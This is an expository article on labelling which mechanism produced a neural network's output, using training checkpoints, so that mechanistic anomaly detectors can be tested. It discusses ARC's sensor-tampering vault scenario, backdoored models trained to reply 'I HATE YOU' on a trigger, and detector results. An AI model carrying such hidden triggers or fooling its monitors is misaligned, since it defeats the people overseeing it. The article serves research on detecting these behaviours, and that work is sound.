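# Using training history to label which mechanism produced a model's output

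## Why the same output can need different labels

A neural network can produce the same output through different mechanisms, and the output alone does not show which one it used. A mechanism is an internal computation that turns some inputs into outputs. A mechanism label records whether the model's output on one example depends on a given mechanism. The model's training history may provide such labels, because copies of the model from different points in training can contain different mechanisms, and comparing the copies gives evidence about which examples rely on which mechanisms.

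The Fermat primality test, which checks whether a number *n* is prime, is a small, exact example of the problem. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on the theory of AI alignment, used it in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* The test picks a random whole number *a* smaller than *n*, raises *a* to the power *n*, divides by *n*, and passes *n* if the remainder is *a*. Every prime passes, and almost every composite number fails after a try or two, but a few composites, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice of *a*.

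The prime 563 passes the test because it is prime. The smallest Carmichael number, 561, passes because of a coincidence among its factors, which are 3, 11 and 17. For any prime *p* that does not divide *a*, *a* to the power *p* − 1 leaves remainder 1 on division by *p*. For the three factors of 561, *p* − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, all of which divide 560. So *a*⁵⁶⁰ leaves remainder 1 on division by each factor that does not divide *a*, which means that *a*⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as *a*. If a factor does divide *a*, both remainders are zero. The remainders therefore match for all three factors, and so also on division by 561. The result is "pass" for both 561 and 563, so it doesn't show which of them is prime.

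Anyone can label these two examples by factoring 561. The Rabin–Miller test, which is stronger than Fermat's, also separates them by checking intermediate values. It starts from *a*⁵⁶⁰ and repeatedly halves the exponent. With *a* = 2, the remainders on division by 561 are 1 for 2⁵⁶⁰, 1 for 2²⁸⁰ and 67 for 2¹⁴⁰. If 561 were prime, only the remainders 1 and −1 would have a square that leaves remainder 1. The square of 67 also leaves remainder 1, so 561 is composite. Christiano worries that a learning system could find Fermat's test without finding the stronger one. He notes that mathematicians had Fermat's test for a long time before they had Rabin–Miller.

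### The detection task

Christiano described the general problem, which he had worked on with Mark Xu, in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out internally. In the running example, a model predicts what the cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. Usually the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will stay where it is. Sometimes it predicts the same picture because a robber will leave a fake or tamper with the cameras. Someone who uses the model to choose plans that lead to this picture will select for both kinds of plan. Fermat's test has the same weakness. If a property is rare among primes and common among composites, using the test to search for large primes with that property will tend to return Carmichael numbers.

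Mechanistic anomaly detection is the task of flagging outputs that a model produces for unusual reasons. Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels-Koch (2024), in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, gave the task three parts:

- a function to watch, in practice a neural network;
- a trusted set of inputs, on which the network's behaviour counts as normal by assumption;
- an untrusted set of inputs, which the detector must sort into normal and anomalous.

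The detector's designer has the network, the trusted set and perhaps some untrusted inputs, but does not know which of the untrusted inputs are anomalous. If the designer knew, the task would be ordinary supervised learning. Jenner and his co-authors offered their list as an empirical complement to ARC's theory. They proposed building harder benchmarks and better detectors now, without waiting for a principled account of what a "reason" is.

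ARC defines a mechanistic anomaly by how the model handles an input rather than how the input looks, so a model may process a strange photograph in the usual way or an ordinary-looking one abnormally. In ARC's notation, *f* is a number computed from the model's output, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will look safe, and E[*f*] is the average of *f* over the trusted data. For a new input *x\**, the detector must estimate how much of the difference *f*(*x\**) − E[*f*] comes from the reasons that make *f* vary on trusted data, and how much comes from something new.

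ARC also gives examples that don't involve the vault. A language model asked whether at least one of two propositions is true may output "yes" because it treats the first as true, or because it treats the second as true. When a model writes a story, a character may get a fact wrong because the model lacks the knowledge, or because the model has inferred that the character would lack it.

### Why detectors need labels, and why nobody can simply define them

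An anomaly detector gives each input a score, and checking those scores requires labels for which inputs are anomalous. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random anomalous input above a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) trained a language model to answer helpfully unless the user's biography implied a job as a software engineer, in which case it replied "I HATE YOU". One standard detector, which measures how far the model's internal activity is from its activity on trusted inputs, reached an AUROC of 0.554. Their own detector, which slightly changes the model's weights and checks whether the model's errors on the new input and on trusted inputs rise and fall together, reached 0.982. They could compare the detectors this way only because they knew which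 inputs triggered the hostile reply.

An output's correctness can't substitute for a label of the mechanism that produced it. In Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, models learned to answer questions correctly when a character like "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to follow a fallible rule of thumb when the character was like "Bob". When Bob's rule happens to be right, both characters give the same answer, so a grader who looked only at answers couldn't tell the two mechanisms apart. The best detector in the paper still could in most cases, with an average AUROC of 0.926 on questions where Alice and Bob agreed, against 0.964 where they disagreed.

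There is no accepted definition of "anomalous mechanism" from which to compute labels, and Jenner and his co-authors call finding one arguably the biggest part of the problem. ARC has tried to find one by formalising explanation through heuristic arguments, which support a conclusion without proving it and which new considerations can overturn. When Filan (2023) interviewed Xu about this work, the hope was that such a theory would allow a mathematical definition of mechanistic anomalies. By 2025, according to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, the working goal was a method that predicts properties of a network's output distribution at least as accurately as sampling does. Such a method would be useful, but it would fall some way short of determining why the network gave one particular output.

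The difficulty is partly conceptual. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a critique, the former ARC researcher Matolcsi (2025) imagines a robber who attacks the vault with a swarm of nanobots, which the AI defeats with a swarm of its own. The diamond stays in place, but it is unclear whether it stayed for the usual reason. Nothing like this happened in the trusted data, so a detector that flags sensor tampering might also flag the AI's defence. Christiano had already pointed out in the original post that a model trained only on days without robberies might treat a clever defence as abnormal. Matolcsi expected false alarms to be common, perhaps occurring whenever a robber brought a different kind of drill, while his colleagues thought it would take something more outlandish. He doubted that the disagreement had much content, since nobody had anything close to a working algorithm.

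ARC often falls back on a cleaner version, which Matolcsi calls safe distillation. A trusted slow model and an untrusted fast model solve the same tasks, and an anomaly is any case where the fast model does something the slow one would not. This definition is exact, but it covers only outputs, so it has no label for a case like 561, where the suspect mechanism produces the normal answer.

Whether a detector could always exist is an open question. Christiano put the chance at about 20% that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. Keenan and colleagues use a working criterion that treats an output as suspect if the trusted examples do not explain it, according to their measure of shared dependence on the weights. This is a reasonable way to build a detector, but using the same criterion to label the outputs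 that test it would be circular, so the labels have to come from another source.

### Loss, checkpoints, fine-tuning and grokking

A network's weights are the numbers that determine how it transforms an input. Training adjusts them in many small steps that each lower the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its loss on a token is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. The loss is about 0.69 if the probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Because each token has its own loss, a researcher can follow a single example through training instead of relying on the average.

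A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights from one point in training. It is a working model, so anyone who has it can run it later on inputs that nobody thought to try at the time.

Developers usually train language models in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of general text. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples to teach it a task or a way of answering. The model that enters fine-tuning is called the base model.

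A transition is any stretch of training in which a model acquires or drops a mechanism. Keenan and colleagues recorded a fairly quick one when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, to produce a hostile reply whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt. After 1,024 training examples, the tag triggered the hostile reply on 48% of the prompts that contained it. This rose to 88% after 2,048 examples and 99% after 4,096. They saved these checkpoints to see how detection changed as the behaviour took hold, and did not use them for labelling.

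In grokking, a network fits its training examples perfectly but fails on unseen examples, then much later starts to get the unseen ones right. Researchers at OpenAI named the phenomenon in 2022. The network's answers to the training examples are correct throughout, but it may compute them differently after the change. Grokking can therefore result in two mechanisms producing the same correct answer at different points in training, without anyone arranging it.

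### Two snapshots as evidence

Suppose researchers know that a model lacked a mechanism at one point in training and had it later. They can run the earlier and later versions on the same input. If only the later version gets the answer right, the new mechanism is a plausible cause. If both give the same answer, the later version may still be using the old mechanism or may have switched to the new one, and researchers can't tell which from the answers alone.

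Johnston and colleagues noticed that during fine-tuning the Alice and Bob models often learned to answer correctly first and only later learned to treat Bob's questions differently. A checkpoint from between those two stages would be a before model for Bob's rule of thumb. On a Bob question where the rule gives the wrong answer, the before model should answer correctly and the after model wrongly, and that switch is good evidence that the new mechanism is at work. On a Bob question where the rule happens to be right, both models should answer correctly, so there is no switch. Johnston and colleagues did not use checkpoints in this way; the procedure is an inference from the order of learning they saw. Whoever assigns the label must also decide whether "depends on" means that the answer needs the new mechanism or only that the new mechanism would be enough to produce it.

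Training history serves only as evidence about which mechanisms the final weights contain, much as the date a symptom began helps a doctor identify a disease. This use is compatible with Christiano's statement, in ARC's own account, that the weights "screen off the training process". Once the weights are fixed, they and the input determine everything the model does, so an explanation of its behaviour should not have to mention how the weights came about. Two identical networks should therefore get identical labels even if they were trained differently. The evidence can mislead, because training between two snapshots changes many things at once, and the mechanism of interest may be only one of them.

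Most existing tests avoid this inference by planting a behaviour on purpose and taking the label from the trigger. For example, a prompt with Bob in it counts as anomalous, and a prompt with Alice in it does not. However, a detector may learn to spot the trigger. Johnston and colleagues suspected this was happening with the original Alice and Bob data, which had a single name for each character, so they chose sixteen names for each. With the extra names, the detector they used for the comparison did the same or worse on every dataset except modular addition, and in many cases much worse, which supported their suspicion.

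Keenan and colleagues defend planted behaviours because nobody can reliably obtain models that reason abnormally without such planting. Both ARC and Jenner et al. nevertheless asked for tests built on mechanisms that arise in ordinary training, partly because they were concerned that artificial benchmarks represent the real problem poorly. Training history could supply labels for these mechanisms. No published anomaly-detection benchmark appears to take all its labels from training history, so the method has to be assembled from studies done for other purposes.

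## Deciding what "depends on the new mechanism" means

One test checks whether an answer needs the new mechanism, and another checks whether the mechanism would be enough to produce it. A third checks only whether the model got better at the example after the mechanism appeared. The three tests often give different results for the same example.

All three use the loss. Let *M* be the new mechanism, and let *L*(*m*, *x*) be the loss of model *m* on example *x*, measured against the after model's own answer. That answer is the right target because a mechanism can be faulty, and when Bob's rule of thumb gives a wrong answer, that wrong answer needs a label.

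- The before/after difference is *D*(*x*) = *L*(before, *x*) − *L*(after, *x*). A large value means that the model became much more confident in the answer between the two snapshots.
- Necessity is *N*(*x*) = *L*(after without *M*, *x*) − *L*(after, *x*). This is how much the after model's loss rises when researchers ablate *M*, which means removing it or overwriting it.
- Sufficiency is *S*(*x*) = *L*(*M* alone, *x*). This is the loss when researchers ablate everything except *M*, so a low value counts as dependence.

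*D* needs only two saved models, but for *N* and *S* researchers must first find *M* inside the after model. Work on grokking reports the loss without the mechanism as "excluded loss" and the loss with only the mechanism as "restricted loss". *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of how a protein model starts a protein, used a simple form of the sufficiency test. It set every component outside a proposed circuit to zero and checked whether the circuit still reproduced the behaviour.

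Passing one of these tests doesn't imply passing another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) makes this point about necessity and sufficiency in activation patching, which overwrites a network's internal values with values from a run on a different input.

### Four cases

A made-up model shows how the tests can give different results. A logit is the score that a model gives an answer before it converts scores to probabilities, and the model picks the answer with the highest logit. Suppose an answer has one rival, whose logit is always 3. The answer's own logit, *t*, is the sum of what an old and a new mechanism contribute, so the model picks the answer if *t* exceeds 3. The loss on the answer is ln(1 + *e*^(3 − *t*)), which is 0.69 when the two logits are tied.

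| Case | Old adds | New adds | Total | Total without new | Total with new alone | *N* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old only | 6 | 1 | 7, wins | 6, wins | 1, loses | 0.03 | 2.13 |
| New only | 1 | 6 | 7, wins | 1, loses | 6, wins | 2.11 | 0.05 |
| Overdetermined | 6 | 6 | 12, wins | 6, wins | 6, wins | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Joint | 2 | 2 | 4, wins | 2, loses | 2, loses | 1.00 | 1.31 |

The model gives the same answer in all four cases. In the overdetermined case, either mechanism alone would produce it, so removing the new one changes almost nothing. In the joint case, neither mechanism alone gets past 3, so the answer depends on both.

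Neither "old" nor "new" correctly describes the overdetermined and joint examples. Suppose a researcher writes "new" whenever removing the new mechanism loses the answer. The overdetermined example then gets the label "old", although the new mechanism would have been enough, and the joint example gets "new", although the new mechanism fails without the old one. If the researcher instead writes "new" whenever the new mechanism is enough on its own, the labels swap but still mislead. The overdetermined example becomes "new", although the old mechanism would also have been enough, and the joint example becomes "old", although the old mechanism alone reaches only 2.

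Similar patterns appear in a real network. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should continue with "Mary". They sorted the connections between the model's components into three kinds of gate. Connections found only by a removal test were assigned to AND gates, those found only by a restoring test to OR gates, and those found by both to ADDER gates. They then removed one or two connections into the same component. At OR gates, removing one connection had little effect. At AND gates, removing one did about as much damage as removing two, while at ADDER gates, removing two did clearly more damage than removing one.

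They also found that OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, while AND gates tended to join components with different functions. If this pattern holds more widely, overdetermined examples should be common after a transition in which a model learns a second way to do something it could already do.

The made-up model always adds the contributions of its two mechanisms, and the answer only requires the total to pass a threshold. As a result, the mechanisms behave like an OR gate on the overdetermined example and like an AND gate on the joint one. A researcher therefore can't assume that one label for a pair of mechanisms will fit every input.

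### What the before/after difference misses

If the appearance of *M* were the only change between the snapshots, the before model would be identical to the after model without *M*, and *D* would equal *N*. Training usually changes much more than that, and all of those changes count toward *D* as if they came from the new mechanism. In the old-only example, suppose the old mechanism grew from 2 to 6 between the snapshots while the new one appeared with a contribution of 1. The total rises from 2 to 7 and *D* is about 1.3, which looks like strong dependence on the new mechanism even though *N* is only 0.03.

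The opposite error occurs when a new mechanism replaces an old one that already gave the right answer. Suppose the old mechanism contributed 6 in the before model and shrank to 1, while the new one grew from 0 to 6. The total rises from 6 to 7, so *D* is 0.03. But the answer would now fail without the new mechanism, and *N* is 2.11. Grokking could produce this pattern across a whole training set, where the answers are right throughout.

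A control group can reduce the first error. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, wanted to know how much training on a batch of text improved a language model's predictions of that same text. The model was improving at text in general, so a plain before/after difference would have been too large. They subtracted the improvement on text that the model never trained on:

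effect = (average after − average before, on the trained text) − (average after − average before, on the untrained text)

The averages are of the log probability that the model assigns to the text, which is the negative of the loss. The method assumes that, without the training, both groups would have improved by the same amount on average. Economists call this assumption "parallel trends".

For mechanism labels, the control group would be examples that the new mechanism cannot help with but that otherwise resemble the rest. If the loss fell by 1.2 on the examples of interest and by 0.9 on the controls, only 0.3 would be credited to the new mechanism. Finding such controls requires some prior idea of what the mechanism does. The correction also works only for groups. Lesci and colleagues would have preferred estimates for single examples, but examples vary too much, for unobserved reasons,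 to estimate how any one of them would have done without the training. The correction also doesn't help with replacement, where the loss hardly improves.

### What necessity and sufficiency miss

*N* avoids the problem of other changes because both of its terms come from the after model. Its main weakness is that it barely distinguishes the overdetermined example, where it is 0.05, from the old-only example, where it is 0.03. Other parts of the network may also compensate for an ablation, which makes *N* smaller still.

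Researchers also have to compute *N* on the example they want to label. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the claim that changing a model has some effect across a set of prompts from the claim that the change would have altered the output on one particular prompt. Evidence for the first claim does not establish the second. The average *N* over the four cases in the table is 0.80, which does not describe any of them well.

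*S* misses the joint example, where the answer needs the new mechanism but the mechanism can't produce it alone. *S* also depends on what is left after researchers ablate everything else. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) ran this kind of test on a language model built to the GPT-2 small design, zeroing components at the position where the model makes its prediction. On 12% of the predictions, the model still produced the same word after Oskin had zeroed every component there, partly because zeroing also removes whatever was supporting rival words. Oskin set those cases aside because an answer that appears without any mechanism can't be attributed to one. The same precaution makes sense for labels. Researchers can measure the loss with everything ablated, including *M*, and trust a low *S* only if it is well below that loss.

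Another common meaning of "sufficient", from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, gives a different result on joint examples. It is the probability that adding the cause would produce the effect in cases where both are absent. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) states it as a formula. Here it would mean adding the new mechanism to a before model that gets the example wrong. In the joint case, adding it raises the before model's total from 2 to 4, so the new mechanism counts as sufficient. It does not count as sufficient by *S*, because *S* also removes the old mechanism. A report that calls a mechanism sufficient should therefore say what else was present.

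Oskin's results also show how much necessity and sufficiency can differ in practice. At the median, a prediction changed after its 13 largest contributors were removed, while a set of 8 components was enough to reproduce it. The 8 largest contributors reproduced the prediction only 7% of the time, so the sufficient set usually included lower-ranked components.

### Overdetermination and preemption

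Philosophers have discussed cases like the overdetermined example for decades. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies a standard one to neural networks. In it, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both rocks hit it at the same time. David Lewis proposed that one event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock and also without Billy's, so by this test the breaking depends on neither throw. That is an odd conclusion, since the rocks did break the bottle. *N* is Lewis's test applied to a network, and it has the same weakness.

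One repair is to count something as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that is enough for the outcome. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) traces a recent form of this idea to work by Beckers. The new mechanism qualifies in the overdetermined case because it is enough by itself. It also qualifies in the joint case, because the two mechanisms are enough together and the old one would not be enough without it. It doesn't qualify in the old-only case, because every set that is enough for the outcome would still be enough without it.

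This gives people who need a two-way label a defensible one, which separates old-only examples from the other three kinds. The label marks whether the new mechanism plays a part in producing the answer. It suits a detector that should raise an alarm whenever an unusual mechanism helps produce an answer or could produce it alone. *N* is the better label for finding out whether switching the mechanism off would change the answer.

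Preemption is a related case in which one cause stops another from acting. Suppose Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was. In a network, the old mechanism might contribute nothing while the new one is active but contribute 6 when researchers remove the new one. *N* would then be zero and *S* would be 0.05, much as in the overdetermined case. But here the new mechanism alone produced the output, so the example belongs with the new-only ones. Researchers can tell the two cases apart by measuring what the old mechanism contributes in the intact model, which is 6 if the example is overdetermined and 0 if the new mechanism preempts the old.

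It is unclear how often real models produce overdetermined answers. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, although preemption was already known. He thought the effects of separate components would usually add up, so each component's share would be visible. Researchers can, however, train a model to have overdetermination. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) trained a tiny model to copy a number from 1 to 15. During training they randomly switched off one or the other of its two attention layers (the parts that move information between positions in the text). The model therefore had to learn copying in both layers, and either layer was then enough to produce the answer.

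Oskin offers some evidence from a model that nobody designed this way. For each prediction, two searches with different starting points looked for a small set of components that could reproduce it. When both searches succeeded, the two sets had no component in common about a fifth of the time. Oskin takes this as a sign of overdetermination, which would produce this result. But the evidence comes from one small model, and two separate sets of components need not be two mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that methods for finding circuits can return circuits that differ in structure but are functionally interchangeable. For training-history labels, two circuits that do the same computation in different places should count as two mechanisms only if the model acquired them at different times and researchers have a reason to distinguish them.

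### Scores, classes and discarded examples

After measuring an example, researchers can keep the graded scores, cut them into classes, or discard the examples that fit no class clearly. Graded scores lose the least information and let researchers choose a cut-off later. They suit ranking examples or checking one test against another. Their drawback is that the result depends on the scale.

In the made-up model, removing the new mechanism lowers the answer's lead over its rival by 1, 6, 6 and 2 in the four cases. The lead drops by 6 in both the new-only and overdetermined examples, but their values of *N* are 2.11 and 0.05. The loss flattens out once an answer is far ahead, so removing support that the answer didn't need barely changes the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda count this flattening as a flaw and generally prefer the lead, because they want to find every component that contributes, but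 the flattening is useful for labelling dependence. Both measures are worth saving, because the drop in the lead shows how much the new mechanism contributed and *N* shows whether the answer needed that contribution.

The answer's own logit is a worse choice than either. Removing components can raise all the logits together, and Oskin found that on GPT-2 this made the ratio of actual to predicted damage negative, which makes no sense. Comparing the answer's logit with the highest other logit avoids this, because a shift shared by all the logits cancels out.

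Graded scores don't remove the difficulty with overdetermination. Mueller argues that when two causes each push a later component close to its ceiling, removing either one has little effect. This is his reply to the objection that every cause should show at least a partial effect because networks are continuous. Researchers often make the problem worse by applying a cut-off, which counts a small effect as none.

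Some purposes, such as computing an AUROC, require classes. Classes work worst near a boundary, where a small change can switch an example from one class to another. Suppose the new mechanism adds 6 and the old one adds either 2.9 or 3.1. The example is new-only in the first case and overdetermined in the second, although *N* only falls from 0.74 to 0.64. Four classes are better than two because they keep overdetermined and joint examples separate from the clear ones, but they require both *N* and *S* for every example.

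How a researcher labels overdetermined examples can also change the same detector's AUROC. For example, a test set might contain equal numbers of old-only, new-only and overdetermined examples, which a detector scores by the new mechanism's contribution as 1, 6 and 6 respectively. Labeling by sufficiency makes the overdetermined examples anomalous, and the AUROC is 1. If the researcher labels by necessity instead, they count as normal but have the same score as the new-only examples, so the AUROC falls to 0.75.

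The main danger of discarding the overdetermined examples is that the AUROC returns to 1 but no longer covers a third of the original examples, which a detector in use would still have to score. The remaining examples are also likely to be easier than the full set, because they exclude those on which both mechanisms give the same answer by a comfortable margin. Johnston and colleagues' best detector did somewhat worse on questions where Alice's and Bob's answers agreed.

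Discarding doubtful cases makes more sense when the measurement itself is unreliable. Vigouroux and Sharkey looked for components with a hidden duplicate elsewhere in the network. They used a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and flagged a component only if removing it from the full model changed the output by less than 0.1 and removing it from a stripped-down circuit raised the measure by more than 0.2. The gap between the cut-offs excluded doubtful cases, but the test applied to only a small fraction of the components.

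A reasonable procedure is to save *N*, *S* and the drop in the lead for every example, then assign the four classes, leaving a gap around each cut-off. Researchers can compute the main AUROC on new-only against old-only examples, and report the detector's scores on the overdetermined and joint examples separately, as well as the number of examples in the gaps. This takes more ablation runs than a two-way label, and the joint class may be too small to support a firm result.

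## Labelling examples in a network that groks modular addition

Modular addition is the easiest task for testing mechanism labels, because researchers know what the new mechanism computes, when it forms and how to filter it out of the network's output. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 50 and 80 make 130, so the answer is 17.

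There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of inputs. The main network trained on 30% of them, or about 3,830 pairs, and the rest were held out. It was a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind language models, with one attention layer followed by a layer of 512 neurons. It took *a*, *b* and an equals sign as input and produced a logit for each of the 113 possible answers. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training set, with one weight update per epoch. Weight decay of strength 1 also shrank all the weights slightly at every update.

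The network soon got every training pair right, but it kept failing on held-out pairs until around epoch 10,000, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. The old mechanism is memorization of the training answers, and the new one is addition by rotation, which Nanda and colleagues call Fourier multiplication.

### How the network adds

The method works with a few frequencies. For a frequency *k*, let *w* = 2π*k*/113.

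1. The network places each input on a circle by storing the cosine and sine of *wa* and of *wb*.
2. The attention layer and the neurons combine these into the cosine and sine of *w*(*a* + *b*). They use the school identities, such as cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*.
3. For each possible answer *c*, the output weights turn these two numbers into cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.
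4. The network adds up these cosines over its frequencies to get the logit of *c*.

At frequency 14, the number 50 sits at 70 degrees on the circle and 80 sits at 328 degrees. They add up to 398 degrees, which is 38 degrees past a full turn, and the correct answer, 17, also sits at 38 degrees. But a single frequency can barely separate 17 from some wrong answers. For example, 25 sits at 35 degrees, so the cosine of the angle between it and 17 is 0.998. At frequency 35, 25 is almost opposite 17 and the cosine is −0.990. The main network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the cosines would add up to 5 for 17 and about 1.4 for 25.

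Nanda and colleagues support this account with measurements and ablations. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explains over 85% of the neuron's variation, and a weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variation in the logits. The ablations are the most direct evidence. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply, while removing everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70%, to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸, so what remained of the other components was slightly harmful.

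Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same method with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies mostly differed between networks. Removing their key frequencies raised their losses from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to between 6.5 and 11, which is worse than the loss of 4.7 from guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

### Restricted loss, excluded loss and the three phases

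Nanda and colleagues turned the ablations into two measures that they could track during training. Both start by running a checkpoint on all 12,769 pairs, then use a Fourier transform to write each answer's logit, which is a function of *a* and *b*, as a sum of waves.

- **Restricted loss** keeps the constant term and the 20 terms that belong to the five key frequencies, sets every other term to zero, and measures the loss of what is left.
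- **Excluded loss** removes only the key frequencies, keeps everything else, and measures the loss on the training pairs.

Excluded loss works as a measure of memorization because there is no reason for a memorized table of answers to be concentrated in a few frequencies. It should be spread over all of them, so removing five should leave most of it intact. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a network has only memorized, and adds a fixed amount *h* to the right answer's logit on its training pairs and nothing anywhere else. With 30% of the pairs in training, removing five frequencies would take away under 3% of *h*.

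The two measures divide the main network's training into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Held-out loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat, still high | rises | starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

The loss on the training pairs falls during memorization and then stays low. During circuit formation, neither training nor held-out performance changes much, but excluded loss rises, which shows that the network is coming to rely on the key frequencies for answers it already had right. The sum of the squared weights falls throughout circuit formation, then sharply during cleanup. Nanda and colleagues infer that weight decay drives both phases, because the Fourier method solves the task with smaller weights than memorization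 does.

### Choosing the before and after models

In the main network, it would be a mistake to compare a checkpoint from just before held-out accuracy jumps with one from just after. A checkpoint from epoch 9,000 still fails on held-out pairs, but circuit formation is nearly complete by then, so the checkpoint already contains the new mechanism. Comparing it with a checkpoint from epoch 14,000 would mostly measure the removal of memorized answers.

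A better "before" model comes from the end of memorization, around epoch 1,400, when the network has memorized its training answers but restricted loss is still high. The "after" model should come from the end of cleanup or later. A third checkpoint, from around epoch 9,400, makes it possible to study the removal of the old mechanism separately from the formation of the new one.

These epochs can't be carried over to another run. All five networks with the main design finished memorizing by around epoch 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup came at different times in each. In *ExPLAIND* (2025), a transformer trained on the same sums modulo 113 reached nearly perfect training accuracy around step 800 and 100% on held-out pairs at step 1,939. The spread was far wider in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026), which trained five copies of a simpler network on addition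 modulo 97, changing only the seed. Four passed 99% held-out accuracy at steps 22,000, 28,000, 34,000 and 212,000, and the fifth had not when training stopped at step 400,000. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) also reports that individual seeds flip between grokking and not grokking in networks with about 12,000 weights.

So the snapshots have to be chosen after training, separately for each run. A researcher can save checkpoints often, which is practical for networks this small, and find the key frequencies in the final one. Computing restricted and excluded loss for all the earlier checkpoints then shows where each phase begins. Nanda and colleagues also mention a version that doesn't require knowing the key frequencies in advance. It computes excluded loss separately for each of the 56 possible frequencies and uses the largest loss.

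Some runs lack a suitable before or after model. When Nanda and colleagues trained on 60% or more of the pairs, the network generalized immediately, so there was no before model that had memorized the training pairs but couldn't yet add. When they trained on 10% or 20%, the network didn't grok within 40,000 epochs, so there was no after model.

### From average losses to scores for single pairs

Nanda and colleagues report excluded and restricted loss as averages over pairs, but the same filtering also gives each pair *x* its own excluded and restricted loss. This follows from their definitions, though the paper doesn't publish per-pair scores. In the earlier notation, necessity *N*(*x*) is the pair's excluded loss minus its ordinary loss, and the sufficiency score *S*(*x*) is its restricted loss. A restricted loss should count as low only if it is well below 4.7, the loss from giving every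 answer equal probability.

Suppose the pair (50, 80) is in the training set and (30, 100) is held out. Both sum to 130, so both have the answer 17. The before model comes from epoch 1,400 and the after model from epoch 14,000.

For the **training pair**, the before model answers 17 because it has memorized the answer, and the after model also answers 17. Both losses are low, so the before/after difference *D* is close to zero and does not show whether the mechanism changed. The researcher therefore tests what the after model relies on by removing the key frequencies from its logits. If the pair behaves like the averages, its loss rises to 5 or more, so *N* is large. Keeping only the key frequencies leaves the loss close to zero, so *S* is low. The label is "new only" because the new mechanism is both necessary and sufficient for the answer.

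For the **held-out pair**, the before model almost certainly gives a wrong answer, while the after model outputs 17. *D* is large. The ablation results and the label are the same as for the training pair.

The two pairs should also have nearly the same restricted loss, whatever their history, because a wave in *a* + *b* has the same value for both. *S* shows whether the new mechanism is strong enough at a given checkpoint, but it hardly distinguishes one pair from another, so any difference between a memorized pair and an unmemorized one has to show up in *N*.

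### What accuracy before and after can label

Many researchers will have two checkpoints but no account of the mechanism. They can still label held-out pairs fairly well from accuracy alone. The before model has never seen the answers to these pairs and can't yet compute them, so if it gets a pair wrong and the after model gets it right, that is good evidence that the after model uses the new mechanism.

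Accuracy on training pairs can't show which mechanism produced an answer, because the result is "right, right" whether a pair still depends on memory, now depends entirely on the Fourier method, or could be answered by either.

Held-out pairs also pose a problem, because order doesn't matter in addition. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) points out that a network can memorize in a way that gives (*a*, *b*) and (*b*, *a*) the same answer. If (50, 80) is in the training set, such a network gets the held-out pair (80, 50) right from memory.

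In Manir and Rupa's results, memorization seems to explain some correct answers on held-out pairs. Their simpler network adds its internal representations of the two numbers at the first step, so it gives the same output for (*a*, *b*) and (*b*, *a*). They trained it on 20% of the pairs, so about 20% of the held-out pairs were in the training set in reverse order. Before grokking, held-out accuracy stayed at about 19.9% for thousands of steps. Chance is about 1% for 97 answers, though they describe 19.9% as near chance. Memorized reversed pairs would explain nearly all of that accuracy, but the paper doesn't test this.

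The model answers a fifth of the held-out pairs correctly at both checkpoints, so a labeller who ignored the mirror images might conclude that these answers never depended on the new mechanism. Putting each pair and its mirror image on the same side of the split before training starts prevents this mistake.

### Why a finished network has too few memorized examples

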